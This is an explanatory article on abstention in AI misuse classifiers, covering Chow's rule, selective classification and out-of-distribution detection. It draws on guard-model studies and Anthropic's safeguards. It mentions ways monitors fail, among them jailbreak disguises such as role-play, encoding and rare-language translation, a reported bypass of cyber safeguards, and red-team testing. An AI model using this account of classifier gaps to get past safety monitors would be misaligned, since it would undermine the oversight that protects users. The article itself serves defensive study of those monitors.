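# The reject option in misuse classifiers: can abstention find new kinds of harmful request?

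## What a misuse classifier is and what it means for one to abstain

A misuse classifier, also called a guard model, scores requests to an AI system, or the system's replies, for harm. It runs alongside the main model and is usually much smaller, and its score determines whether the user receives the main model's answer. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, GovAI's August 2026 survey of what frontier developers do, lists this kind of monitoring as one of five practices against extreme misuse. The others are filtering training data, post-training, access control and evaluation before release.

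Most misuse classifiers judge a request either harmful or harmless. A classifier can also be built to abstain, which means it gives no verdict and the request goes to a human reviewer or a stronger model. Machine-learning researchers call this a reject option. The name is confusing here because abstaining does not mean refusing the user.

Abstention looks attractive for misuse classifiers because nobody can label examples of a harm that nobody has thought of yet. If a classifier abstained on the first requests of a new kind, reviewers would see them and could add them to the training data. It is much less clear that this would happen reliably, when such requests are rare and labels are few, than that abstention is useful in general.

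### From a list of harms to a verdict

Developers usually start from a taxonomy, a fixed list of the harm families the classifier should recognise. A harm family is a group of requests for the same kind of harmful material, such as fraud scripts or weapons instructions. The developers collect or generate labelled examples of each family, train a model on them to score requests, and choose a threshold above which the classifier flags a request.

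*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) gives a simple example of a misuse classifier. The classifier produces seven scores, one for each harm category, and each category has its own threshold, 0.5 by default. It has no separate score for "safe", so a request counts as safe when none of the seven scores crosses its threshold. Operators can change a threshold without retraining the model, but they cannot add a category that way.

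Other systems start from a constitution, a written set of rules about what is harmful and what is allowed. In *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open-weights classifier, each harmful constitution branches into categories, subcategories and finally training records, and it includes harmless examples close to the boundary as well as harmful ones. The label set also has a "general" entry, a catch-all for harm. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, works in a similar order. For the revision that it describes in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff rewrote the constitution with comments from experts, built new training data from it, retrained the classifier, and checked that harmful and dual-use content still set it off. (Dual-use content can serve good or bad ends.)

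A classifier can screen the request, the reply, or both. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 such systems from 17 developers, some of them specialised classifiers and some general language models prompted to act as judges. The best systems of both types caught 93% to 96% of ordinary harmful content, and the specialised ones ran about five times faster. These figures describe clear cases, because the test set left out borderline requests. *BELLS-O* also left out Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which outside developers cannot install around their own systems.

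### Named harms, and what lies outside them

According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with classifiers for three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which is the use of a model's outputs to train a competitor. Anthropic later published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers are and are not meant to stop. They should block all prohibited uses, which include ransomware, malware development and attacks on the internet's routing system. High-risk dual use covers the work of professional penetration testers, such as writing exploits, and Anthropic expects to block it until it can better tell who is asking. Low-risk dual use includes searches for flaws that other tools can already find. Many of these requests should pass, though the classifiers still block a large fraction. Debugging, patching and log analysis count as benign.

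The list of out-of-scope matters includes fraud and scams without malware, game cheating, captcha solving, and theft from crypto wallets. Separate classifiers cover some of these, and Anthropic does not regard others as harmful. So a request for a fraud script can pass the cyber classifiers even when they work as intended, and stopping it requires a separate classifier for fraud.

A classifier that blocks broadly gives some protection against unforeseen kinds of misuse within the areas it covers. Anthropic sets its thresholds so that the classifiers fire on many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". At launch the biology classifier blocked almost every biology question, so a new kind of biological misuse would very likely have triggered it too, even if nobody had labelled an example. That protection shrinks as the classifiers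 become more precise. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the August revision cut biology interventions by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, and some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the current model, Fable 5.2, still has safeguards in both areas.

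### What can follow a flag

The simplest response to a flag is to block the answer. When a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5 at launch, an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user received a notice. This fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. Developers who build on Fable 5 can see which classifier flagged a request, and Anthropic distinguishes a classifier's block from a refusal by the main model.

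Human review is slower and mostly happens afterwards. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly, it says, to detect complex and novel attacks, and it logs every time a person looks at that traffic. Outsiders also report new problems. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon who had been looking for a gap in Fable 5's cyber safeguards reported a way round them, and Anthropic trained an improved classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Abstention played no part in this repair.

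A flag can also send the exchange to a stronger classifier. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a production-grade system of this kind, which Anthropic built around Claude Sonnet 4.5 to prevent help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the internal values that the main model computes anyway while it writes. The probe therefore adds almost no cost, and it can score every exchange as the reply appears. When its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, which the team fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines the two:

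z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Each z is a logit, a raw score before conversion to a probability. The second classifier reads the reply together with the request, because a harmful reply may look innocent without that context.

The team ran this system in shadow deployment for a month from 1 December 2025. It scored real traffic without controlling what users received. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal, or about one escalated exchange in 110. The system used about a fortieth of the computation needed to run a single full classifier on every exchange. Using less computation did not obviously weaken the defence. Attackers recruited by Anthropic spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system and found one high-risk vulnerability. None found a single technique that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions.

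This resembles abstention, since the first stage passes hard cases on, but it uses a different rule. Let s(x) be the first-stage score of an exchange x. The probe escalates on suspicion, when s(x) > t for some threshold t. A classifier that escalated on uncertainty would do so when a < s(x) < b, a band in the middle of the scale, and would block the highest scores outright. The two rules differ mainly in how they treat high scores, since an exchange with a low score passes under both. The second stage isn't specialized for unfamiliar harms either, because the team trained both stages on data about the same classes of weapon.

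### Two reasons to abstain

Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of the field, write a model m with a reject option as

m(x) = h(x) if the model accepts its own prediction, and m(x) = ∅ if it does not,

where h(x) is the ordinary prediction and ∅ stands for abstaining. They distinguish two grounds for returning ∅.

One reason to abstain is ambiguity. The model cannot recover the right label for a request, either because harmful and harmless cases overlap there or because the model is too simple to separate them. Let η(x) be the posterior probability that request x is harmful, given everything in it. With overlap, η(x) is near one half, and more training data of the same sort will not change it. In penetration testing, for example, a hired tester and an attacker can send the same words, and the text often doesn't show whether the system's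 owner has given permission. Chow's rule, the classical account of when to abstain, deals with cases like this. Anthropic's classifiers block these requests instead of abstaining.

The other reason to abstain is novelty, which means that the request is too unlike the training data for the prediction to be trusted. Hendrickx and colleagues list several causes, including gaps in the training set, inputs built to mislead the model, and drift in the data over time. The model may still give a novel request a score close to 0 or 1, because the score measures which side of a learned boundary the request falls on, not how far it is from the training examples. A rule based on the classifier's confidence and a rule based on distance from the training data can therefore disagree about the same request.

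A novel harm family is one with no labelled examples in the classifier's training data. A new wording of a known harm is not a novel family, even if the text looks just as strange. Waibl and colleagues separate the two by using 11 categories of harm and 13 techniques of disguise, such as role-play, encoding and translation into rarely used languages. For their jailbreak test, they wrapped 720 plain requests, 620 of them harmful, in these techniques, which changed the wording but not the harm. Specialised classifiers had kept pace with general language models on plain requests, but the general models had the higher median detection rate on three of four jailbreak datasets. Performance on plain requests is thus a poor guide to performance on disguised ones, and neither test contains a harm from outside the 11 categories. A new disguise calls for more examples under an existing label, while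 a novel family calls for a new label and perhaps a new policy.

The boundary between one family and the next is partly the taxonomy writer's choice. In Anthropic's list, for example, phishing that delivers malware is a prohibited cyber use, while social engineering without malware belongs to another family.

### Three outcomes for a request from a novel family

Suppose a classifier covers fraud, malware and weapons, and people begin to ask for text that tricks other people's AI shopping agents into overpaying. No training example covers this. The fraud score may still pass its threshold, so the classifier blocks the request and wrongly logs it as fraud. That protects the intended victim but gives the developer no particular reason to look at the request. The classifier may instead abstain, and a reviewer reads the request. Or every score may stay low and the request passes as safe, which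 is the default in any design where "safe" only means that no category fired.

Abstention is meant to lead to a review, and it should count as discovery only when that review happens. Most evaluations check only whether the system flagged a request, so they will count a harmful request blocked under the wrong label as a success. A catch-all label, like the one in *HaloGuard 1.0*, falls between abstaining and mislabelling. The system blocks the request without misnaming it, and a developer could search the requests under that label for new patterns. *ProGuard* (2025) tests discovery more directly. The model must decide whether a given risk fits any listed category and, if not, suggest a plausible name for it.

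### Counting the errors

The standard measures come from a table of counts. The one below uses invented figures for 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags, here 999 of 99,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 90 of 1,089, or about 8%. Precision is low here because harmful requests are rare. The base rate, which is the share of all traffic that belongs to a given family or, in this table, to harm of any kind, is 0.1%, so even a small error rate on harmless requests produces far more false flags than correct ones.

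This effect is usually hard to see in benchmark results. The request test of Waibl and colleagues has 1,100 harmful items and 300 harmless ones. On that test, a classifier with the same 90% recall and 1% false-positive rate would flag 990 harmful items and 3 harmless ones, a precision of 99.7%.

Overall recall can also hide a complete failure on a new family of requests. If five of the 100 harmful requests belong to such a family, all five may be among the ten that the classifier passed. Recall on that family would then be zero, even though overall recall is 90%.

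A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the requests it gives a 0.8 probability of harm are harmful. Abstaining at low confidence depends on calibration because the rule treats the score as a probability. Cunningham and colleagues use the word differently. In several experiments, they "calibrated" each classifier by choosing the threshold at which it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This sets the classifier's refusal rate on such conversations, but a score of 0.8 may still correspond to a quite different chance of harm.

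## The case for abstaining when confidence is low

A classifier that abstains at low confidence can do so without examples of a new harm. It needs only the score it already produces and a range of scores that counts as unsure. For instance, a request for text that fools other people's shopping agents may look partly like fraud and partly like ordinary programming. If so, its score should fall in that range, and a person will read the request.

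The rule also directs reviewers' time to the requests where errors are most likely. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, it will misjudge half of the requests it scores at 0.5, so a reviewer who reads 100 of them prevents about 50 errors. Reading 100 requests scored at 0.99 prevents about one. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, makes this argument for machine learning in general. Models do well on typical cases and worse on outliers and cases near the boundary between two labels, so a system can decide the easy cases itself and leave the rest to experts. Rabanser adds that high uncertainty can give early warning that a model is receiving data unlike its training data, which abstention would need to be useful against new kinds of harmful request.

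### Chow's rule

The theory began with machines that read print. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) asked when a machine should leave a character unread because wear or electrical noise had damaged it. A short calculation shows that it should do so when the posterior probability falls below a threshold.

Let a correct verdict cost 0, a wrong verdict 1 and an abstention c. Write η_y(x) for the posterior probability of label y given request x. If the classifier answers y, it is wrong with probability 1 − η_y(x), and that is also its expected cost. The cheapest answer is therefore the label with the highest posterior, at an expected cost of 1 − max_y η_y(x). Abstaining costs c whatever the true label is. So the classifier should abstain when c < 1 − max_y η_y(x), or

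abstain when max_y η_y(x) < 1 − c.

The overall loss is an average over requests, and the decision on one request does not affect the loss on another. Choosing the action with the lowest loss for each request therefore also minimizes the overall loss.

With only two labels, harmful and harmless, the posteriors are η(x) and 1 − η(x). Both must be below 1 − c, which gives a band:

abstain when c < η(x) < 1 − c.

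At the edges of the abstention band, guessing and abstaining have the same expected loss. The band exists only if c is below 0.5, because the better of two guesses is never wrong more than half the time. If c is 0.2, the classifier abstains at probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8.

Chow's rule doesn't require exact probabilities. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) point out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* that when c is 0.2, a classifier must determine whether η is above 0.8, but not whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. They use this to build the rule from two ordinary classifiers that give no probabilities. By weighting false positives and false negatives differently, they train one to flag requests with η above c and the other to flag those with η above 1 − c. If both flag a request, the system classifies it as harmful; if neither does, it classifies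 it as harmless. If only the more sensitive one flags it, the system abstains.

The argument also holds when errors carry different penalties. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states the rule for a general loss, meaning any numerical penalty for a wrong prediction. Under this rule, the classifier abstains when the expected loss of its prediction is at least c.

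### How many errors an abstention removes

In a later paper, Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out how the error rate falls as the classifier abstains more. Let R(c) be the reject rate, the share of requests on which the classifier abstains when abstaining costs c. Let E(c) be the share of all requests on which it gives a wrong verdict. Then

E(c) = −∫₀ᶜ t dR(t).

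To see why, suppose the penalty for abstaining rises slightly from t. The classifier now decides a few requests on which it used to abstain, and its best guess on each is wrong with probability about t. If these requests make up a share −dR of traffic, they add t · (−dR) to the error rate. Adding these contributions as t rises from 0 to c gives the formula.

The slope of the trade-off is therefore dE/dR = −c, so at the margin, 100 more abstentions remove 100c errors. Suppose, with invented figures, that a classifier handles 1,000 requests. Its best guess has a 1% chance of being wrong on 900 of them, a 10% chance on 60 and a 40% chance on the remaining 40.

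| Cost of abstaining, c | Abstentions | Expected errors | Error rate on decided requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 31 | 3.1% |
| 0.2 | 40 | 15 | 1.6% |
| 0.05 | 100 | 9 | 1.0% |

The first 40 abstentions remove 16 errors and the next 60 remove only 6. Combes and Ferrie (2015) find the same diminishing return in *Cost of postselection in decision theory*, which applies Chow's analysis to measurements of quantum states. They also note that if abstaining carries no penalty, a system that always abstains is as good as any other. An operator who wants useful verdicts therefore has to assign some penalty to review.

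The abstention rate also has an upper limit. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) derives an inequality that in the notation used here is R(c) ≤ E₀/c, where E₀ is the error rate of the same classifier when it never abstains. The limit holds because each request on which the classifier abstains would have been an error with probability at least c. A classifier that errs on 1% of requests without abstaining will therefore abstain on at most 5% of them when c is 0.2. An accurate classifier cannot send its reviewers an overwhelming number of requests under this rule, provided that its probabilities are right and all errors are equally serious.

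Chow's formula also lets the operator of a guard model estimate its error rate without labelling any live traffic, because the formula needs only the reject rates, which the operator can get by counting abstentions. But the calculation assumes that the classifier's probabilities are accurate. If the classifier is confidently wrong about a family of requests, it rarely abstains on them, and the formula gives an error rate that is too low.

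### When a missed harm costs more than a wrongful block

Misuse classifiers do not face equal costs. Passing on instructions for a weapon is far worse than blocking a chemistry student's homework. Let a missed harm cost M, a wrongful block B and a review r. For a request with probability η of being harmful, the expected costs are

- pass: Mη
- block: B(1 − η)
- review: r

Review is cheaper than passing when Mη > r, so when η > r/M. It is cheaper than blocking when B(1 − η) > r, so when η < 1 − r/B. Together,

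review when r/M < η < 1 − r/B.

Hu (2011) gives these thresholds in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, along with the condition that r must be less than MB/(M + B) for a band to exist. If r is higher, the operator does better to pass or block every request without abstaining, and should block when η exceeds B/(M + B).

Take M = 1,000, B = 5 and r = 1. The band then runs from 0.001 to 0.8.

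| Probability of harm, η | Cost of passing | Cost of blocking | Cost of review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 1 | Pass |
| 0.005 | 5 | 4.98 | 1 | Review |
| 0.1 | 100 | 4.5 | 1 | Review |
| 0.5 | 500 | 2.5 | 1 | Review |
| 0.9 | 900 | 0.5 | 1 | Block |

Only the ratios r/M and r/B matter, so the units are arbitrary. A review band exists here as long as the loss from a review is less than about 4.98, almost the same as the loss from a wrongful block. The two values are close because a missed harm is so much worse that the realistic alternative to reviewing a doubtful request is to block it.

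These unequal losses make the case for abstention considerably stronger, because even a score far from one half can now count as low confidence. If a classifier gives a request a 1% chance of being harmful, it should still send the request to review, since a 1% chance of losing 1,000 is an expected loss of 10, and a review loses only 1. A request from a novel harm family should therefore be reviewed whenever the classifier gives it more than a one in a thousand chance of being harmful. The drawback is that the classifier must distinguish a probability of 0.0005 from one of 0.002, and many harmless requests may also score above the threshold.

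The calculation assumes that reviewers are always right, but even a small error rate can matter more than the cost of their time. Hu's general version can drop this assumption because it lets the cost of a review depend on the true label. Suppose reviewers miss 2% of the harmful requests they read. The expected cost of a review is then 1 + 0.02 × 1,000 × η, or 1 + 20η. The bottom of the band barely moves, but the top falls from 0.8 to 0.16, because above that point blocking a request has a lower expected cost than reviewing it.

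The same formulas help explain why Anthropic's two-stage system escalates on suspicion and has no upper cut-off. The top of the band is 1 − r/B. If the loss from running the next-stage model (r) is tiny compared with the loss from a wrongful block (B), this is close to 1, and the system should escalate nearly everything above the lower threshold.

### Setting a target instead of a price

Few developers would care to say how many wrongful blocks equal one missed weapons request. Selective classification avoids the question by describing a system through two quantities that people can measure. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define a selective classifier as a pair (f, g), where f is an ordinary classifier and g(x) is the probability that the system gives f's verdict on request x instead of abstaining. Its coverage and selective risk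 are

Φ(f, g) = E[g(X)]

R(f, g) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / Φ(f, g),

where ℓ is the loss, for instance 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Coverage is the share of requests that the classifier decides, and selective risk is the average loss on those requests. The two pull against each other. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, the system could have full coverage with a risk of 3.1%, 96% coverage with 1.6%, or 90% coverage with 1%. El-Yaniv and Wiener call this the risk-coverage trade-off, and they set out to find which combinations are achievable.

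Their own results concern an idealised setting without noise, in which at least one of the rules that the learner considers labels every case correctly. Here a system can avoid errors altogether. It keeps every rule that fits the training data, gives a verdict when all of them agree, and abstains when any two differ. The correct rule is among those it keeps, so a unanimous verdict cannot be wrong. If the learner considers |F| rules and has m training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the coverage is at least

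1 − O(|F| + ln(1/δ)) / m.

The reject rate shrinks in proportion to 1/m. With infinitely many rules, the coverage guarantee can disappear. For linear classifiers, El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a distribution on which any system that guarantees zero risk must abstain on everything.

El-Yaniv and Wiener's result is probably the most favourable theoretical one for anyone who hopes that abstention will catch new harms. Their classifier answers only when all the rules that fit its training data agree, so its answer is right whenever the correct rule is among them, even if future requests don't resemble past ones. But that rule must also be correct for the new kind of harm, and nobody can check this for requests that nobody has seen. Human labels for harm are also noisy, so the correct rule may not fit all of them. El-Yaniv and Wiener also remark that the best strategy in their setting is not the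 common practice of putting a threshold on a confidence score, so their guarantee doesn't cover a guard model that abstains on middling scores.

For trained classifiers with noisy labels, the target can take one of three forms. An operator can put a price on abstention, as Chow did. The operator can instead fix the highest acceptable selective risk and ask for as much coverage as possible, or fix the lowest acceptable coverage and ask for the smallest risk. The last version suits a team with a review budget: if reviewers can read 2% of requests, coverage must be at least 98%. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, proved that all three problems have the same form of solution. Let r(x) be the conditional risk, the expected loss from giving a verdict on x. The optimal system

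- gives its verdict when r(x) < α,
- abstains when r(x) > α,
- and, when r(x) = α, gives its verdict with some fixed probability.

The three problems differ only in how to find α. When abstention carries a penalty, α equals that penalty. In the other two problems, α depends on the target and the distribution of requests, and in practice developers tune it on data. The third line matters when many requests share exactly the same risk, because the system may then have to decide some and abstain on others to hit its target.

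The proof shows that the same selection rule is optimal for any fixed classifier, even a mediocre one, so a developer can add abstention to an existing guard model without changing the model. The system only has to rank requests by risk, and Franc and colleagues call any number that preserves this ranking a proper uncertainty score. A score that is far too high everywhere works as well as an accurate one if it ranks the requests correctly, because the developer can tune α to compensate.

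### A guarantee from a labelled sample

An optimal rule is of limited use to an operator who doesn't know the true risk at a given threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, supply a way to bound it. Their algorithm takes a trained classifier f, any confidence score for its verdicts, a labelled sample of m cases, a target risk r* and a tolerance δ. It considers systems that give a verdict when the confidence score reaches a threshold θ, and it runs a binary search over thresholds for the best bound that guarantees the target. It returns a selective classifier and a bound on that classifier's risk. *Trading via Selective Classification* (2021), which uses the algorithm, writes the guarantee as

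Pr{R(f, g) > r*} < δ,

where the probability is over the random draw of the labelled sample. With δ at 0.05, fewer than one sample in 20 would lead the algorithm to a system whose true selective risk exceeds the target.

The guarantee holds even when the confidence score is poor, although the algorithm may then have to abstain on a large share of requests to meet the target. This is an advantage over Chow's formula, which fails without warning when the probabilities are wrong. However, the algorithm bounds the average risk over all the requests that the classifier decides. Like overall recall, that average can hide a complete failure on a rare harm family.

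### What the proofs take for granted

Chow's derivation treats the posterior η as known, but a guard model has to estimate it. Charoenphakdee and colleagues note that such estimates can be unreliable when the model has the wrong form or is very flexible, as neural networks are. Errors matter most near a threshold, where they can change the decision. In the example with unequal costs, a request with a true probability of 0.002 and an estimate of 0.0005 is allowed without review, at an expected cost of 2, whereas a review would have cost 1. Once the estimates contain errors, a single threshold on the highest posterior is also no longer optimal, and separate thresholds for each label can give a better trade-off.

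Recalibration is the usual remedy, but it is only a partial one, because common methods rescale the scores without changing their order. If the classifier ranks a dangerous request as safer than a harmless one, it will still do so afterwards. Rabanser shows that the gap between a real selective classifier and a perfect one has five sources: noise in the labels, a model that is too simple, bad ranking, too small a sample for choosing the threshold, and a remainder that includes changes in the data. Recalibration that preserves order cannot fix bad ranking, and abstention depends on ranking, according to the result of Franc and colleagues.

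Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee also requires the distribution of requests to stay the same, because it covers only future cases that come from the same source as the labelled sample. People who misuse AI systems have a strong incentive to break this condition, because those who find a kind of request that gets past the classifier will send more of it.

Finally, the training data must include every class. The posteriors over the listed labels sum to 1, so a classifier with labels for fraud, malware, weapons and safe must divide all the probability among those four, even when a request fits none of them. A harmful-or-harmless classifier has a label that covers new harms, but it has learned what "harmful" looks like only from the families in its training data. Chow's rule deals with ambiguity and doesn't ensure that η falls inside the review band for a family missing from that data.

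### Evidence from guard models

In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) of Microsoft tested selective acceptance on current guard models. They wanted to find a guard's mistakes in traffic that privacy rules forbid people to read. Many commercial guards return a verdict without a probability, so the researchers built separate models that take the request and the guard's verdict and estimate the probability that the verdict is correct. The system accepts the verdict if the estimate reaches a threshold. Otherwise it abstains and can send the request to a stronger automated judge where the privacy rules permit.

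The team used three open-weights guards: Granite Guardian 3.1 2B, Qwen3Guard 8B and GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B. They tested on 13 public datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, hidden instructions in documents, attempts to extract information, and harmless requests. They left out one dataset at a time, trained the correctness estimators on the other twelve, and tested them on the one left out. This is harder than a test on familiar traffic, but it falls short of a test on novel harm families because most of the left-out datasets had a closely related dataset among the twelve. When AdvBench was left out, for example, the estimators could still learn from HarmBench, which the team puts in the same category.

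Averaged over the datasets, the guards' verdicts were right only 58% to 69% of the time, and the guards missed 46% to 59% of the items they should have flagged. The correctness estimates still sorted right verdicts from wrong ones. Faulkner and colleagues summarise this with the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Without any ranking, the area was between 0.330 and 0.438 for the three guards. The best ranking for each guard roughly halved it, to between 0.170 and 0.217.

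With the observed error rate held to 10% or less, the best estimators let the system keep between 23.8% and 36.1% of the guards' verdicts. With a 15% limit, it could keep 37.5% to 52.0%. The estimators did not need to be large models, since a small neural network using text embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning) gave the best ranking for Granite Guardian, though it did less well with the strongest guard. When coarse, noisy fingerprints replaced the embeddings to protect privacy, the system could keep only 14.4% of GPT-OSS-Safeguard's verdicts at the 10% error limit, and under 2% for each of the other guards.

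These results support the main argument for abstention, that a score can pick out the verdicts most likely to be wrong, even on datasets the estimator has not seen. They are less encouraging about workload, because a system that keeps 36.1% of verdicts sends the other 63.9% elsewhere. Ordinary traffic contains far fewer attacks than these datasets, so the same guards would probably make fewer errors on it and need fewer abstentions, but the study did not measure live traffic. The team also used the test results to find the 10% and 15% operating points, whereas an operator would have to set the threshold in advance, without knowing which verdicts were wrong.

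Calibration did not carry over to new datasets. Even for the best pairing of guard and estimator, the stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 20 percentage points on average. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to rank verdicts but not to estimate accuracy. That advice fits the theory of Franc and colleagues, which requires only a correct ranking. But because the scores are poorly calibrated, an operator can't simply insert them into the cost formulas and expect the band from 0.001 to 0.8 to be in the right place.

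The team also prompted GPT-5.4, a general language model, with ten labelled examples and asked it whether each verdict was correct. This gave no probabilities to rank by, but it found errors better than the trained estimators. With Granite Guardian, two of the three prompt versions did better than trusting every verdict on 11 of the 13 missing datasets. The exceptions were OpenOrca, which contains harmless requests, and LLMail, the only dataset the team classed as extraction. The LLMail result bears on unfamiliar misuse because that dataset comes closer than most of the others to a kind of attack unlike any in the training data. However, one dataset is weak evidence, and the failure may have other causes.

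### Guards with a middle label

Some developers add a label between "safe" and "unsafe". Nvidia's Aegis training data labels ambiguous text "Needs Caution", and Nvidia released one guard that treats this label as unsafe and another that treats it as safe. Qwen3Guard's middle label is "controversial". An operator could send everything with a middle label to reviewers, which would be much like abstention.

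A guard learns the middle label, however, from examples that annotators found borderline, so it needs labelled data, which abstention at low confidence was supposed to make unnecessary. The guard can be highly confident that a request is "controversial", or unsure whether it is "controversial" or "safe". Chow's rule still applies, so with c at 0.2 the guard abstains whenever none of the three posteriors reaches 0.8.

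## The case for a separate detector of unusual requests

Chow's rule measures only doubt about a label, and a classifier can assign a label with high confidence to a request unlike anything in its training data. Some researchers therefore argue that a system meant to find new harms needs a separate novelty score, which measures how unlike the training data a request is, whatever label the classifier would give it.

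Supporters also argue that developers can't list every harm in advance but can sample ordinary use of their systems. *TRUST THE TYPICAL* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual approach as a race that favours the attacker, who needs only one kind of request outside the classifier's training data, while defenders must keep extending their catalogue of harms. It proposes learning what safe requests look like and flagging whatever departs from them. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) argues similarly that a classifier trained on labelled harm works only to the extent that the labels cover the harms it will face in use.

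Ganguly and colleagues add that adversarial prompts must depart from natural language to exploit a model's weaknesses. This is plausible for encoded text or elaborate role-play, but less obviously true of a plainly worded request for a new kind of harm, the case that matters most for finding new families of harmful request.

### One rule for doubt and unfamiliarity

A system can abstain for both reasons at once, and Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, worked out the best way to do it. Out-of-distribution (OOD) cases are those from a source unlike the one that produced the training data. Let P_in be the distribution of familiar requests, P_out that of unfamiliar ones, and P_te the mixture that arrives in live use. The system has a classifier h and a rule r, where r(x) = 1 means that it abstains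 on request x. The aim is to minimise

(1 − c_fn) · P_in(h(x) ≠ y, r(x) = 0) + c_fn · P_out(r(x) = 0)

while keeping P_te(r(x) = 1) at or below a budget b. The first term counts wrong verdicts on familiar requests. The second counts unfamiliar requests that get any verdict at all, and the weight c_fn, between 0 and 1, sets how much they matter. A novel request that the system blocks under the wrong label therefore counts as a failure, which suits a developer who wants reviewers to see it.

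As with selective classification, prices can replace the budget. The problem then becomes to minimise

(1 − c_in − c_out) · P_in(h(x) ≠ y, r(x) = 0) + c_in · P_in(r(x) = 1) + c_out · P_out(r(x) = 0),

where c_in is the price of abstaining on a familiar request and c_out the price of deciding an unfamiliar one. These two constants absorb the weight, the budget and the share of traffic that is familiar.

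The best decision on a single request x now follows from comparing two costs. Abstaining costs c_in · P_in(x). Giving the most probable label costs (1 − c_in − c_out) · P_in(x) · [1 − max_y P_in(y|x)] if the request is familiar, plus c_out · P_out(x) for the chance that it isn't. Dividing both by P_in(x) gives the rule that Narasimhan and colleagues state as Lemma 3.1. The system should abstain when

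(1 − c_in − c_out) · [1 − max_y P_in(y|x)] + c_out · P_out(x)/P_in(x) > c_in.

The expression in square brackets is the label doubt from Chow's rule. The fraction P_out(x)/P_in(x) is a density ratio, which is high when x is much more typical of outside data than of familiar data. The rule takes a weighted sum of the two. If P_in(x) is zero, meaning such requests never appear in familiar traffic, the system always abstains.

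Two older rules are special cases. If deciding an unfamiliar request carries no penalty (c_out = 0), the second term vanishes and the system abstains when label doubt exceeds c_in/(1 − c_in), which is Chow's rule. If c_in + c_out = 1, mistakes on familiar requests carry no weight, so the first term vanishes and the system abstains when the density ratio exceeds c_in/(1 − c_in). Statisticians call this second rule density-based rejection, and it does not use the classifier's output.

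The table below applies the combined rule with c_in = 0.1 and c_out = 0.4 to four invented requests.

| Request | Highest posterior | Density ratio | Doubt term | Unfamiliarity term | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and clear | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.029 | Verdict |
| Familiar but ambiguous | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.125 | 0.004 | 0.129 | Abstain |
| Unfamiliar, confident score | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.010 | 0.120 | 0.130 | Abstain |
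| Somewhat doubtful, somewhat unfamiliar | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.060 | 0.048 | 0.108 | Abstain |

Chow's rule with an abstention cost of 0.2 would abstain only on the ambiguous request. A rule that abstained whenever the density ratio passed 0.25 would abstain only on the unfamiliar request with a confident score. Neither rule would abstain on the last request, because it is only moderately ambiguous and moderately unfamiliar.

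With these penalties, the combined rule is Chow's rule with a threshold that rises with the density ratio. The system abstains when the highest posterior is below 0.8 + 0.8 × the density ratio. When the ratio is above 0.25, the threshold exceeds 1, so the system always abstains. Narasimhan and colleagues conclude that a fixed confidence threshold can't solve the combined problem. They also prove that when the training data lack a whole class, confidence can be higher on inputs the system should reject than on inputs it should accept.

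### Estimating the ratio

The rule requires P_out, the distribution of requests that nobody has yet seen. Narasimhan and colleagues offer two ways around this difficulty.

The first method uses only familiar data. It takes any existing confidence score as an estimate of the highest posterior and any existing novelty score as an estimate of P_in(x)/P_out(x), and puts both into the rule. A developer could therefore add a novelty score to a guard model already in use without retraining it. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that the extra loss compared with the ideal system is at most a fixed multiple of the errors in the two estimates. But this bound is high if the novelty score is inaccurate, and familiar data alone can't show where unfamiliar requests will fall.

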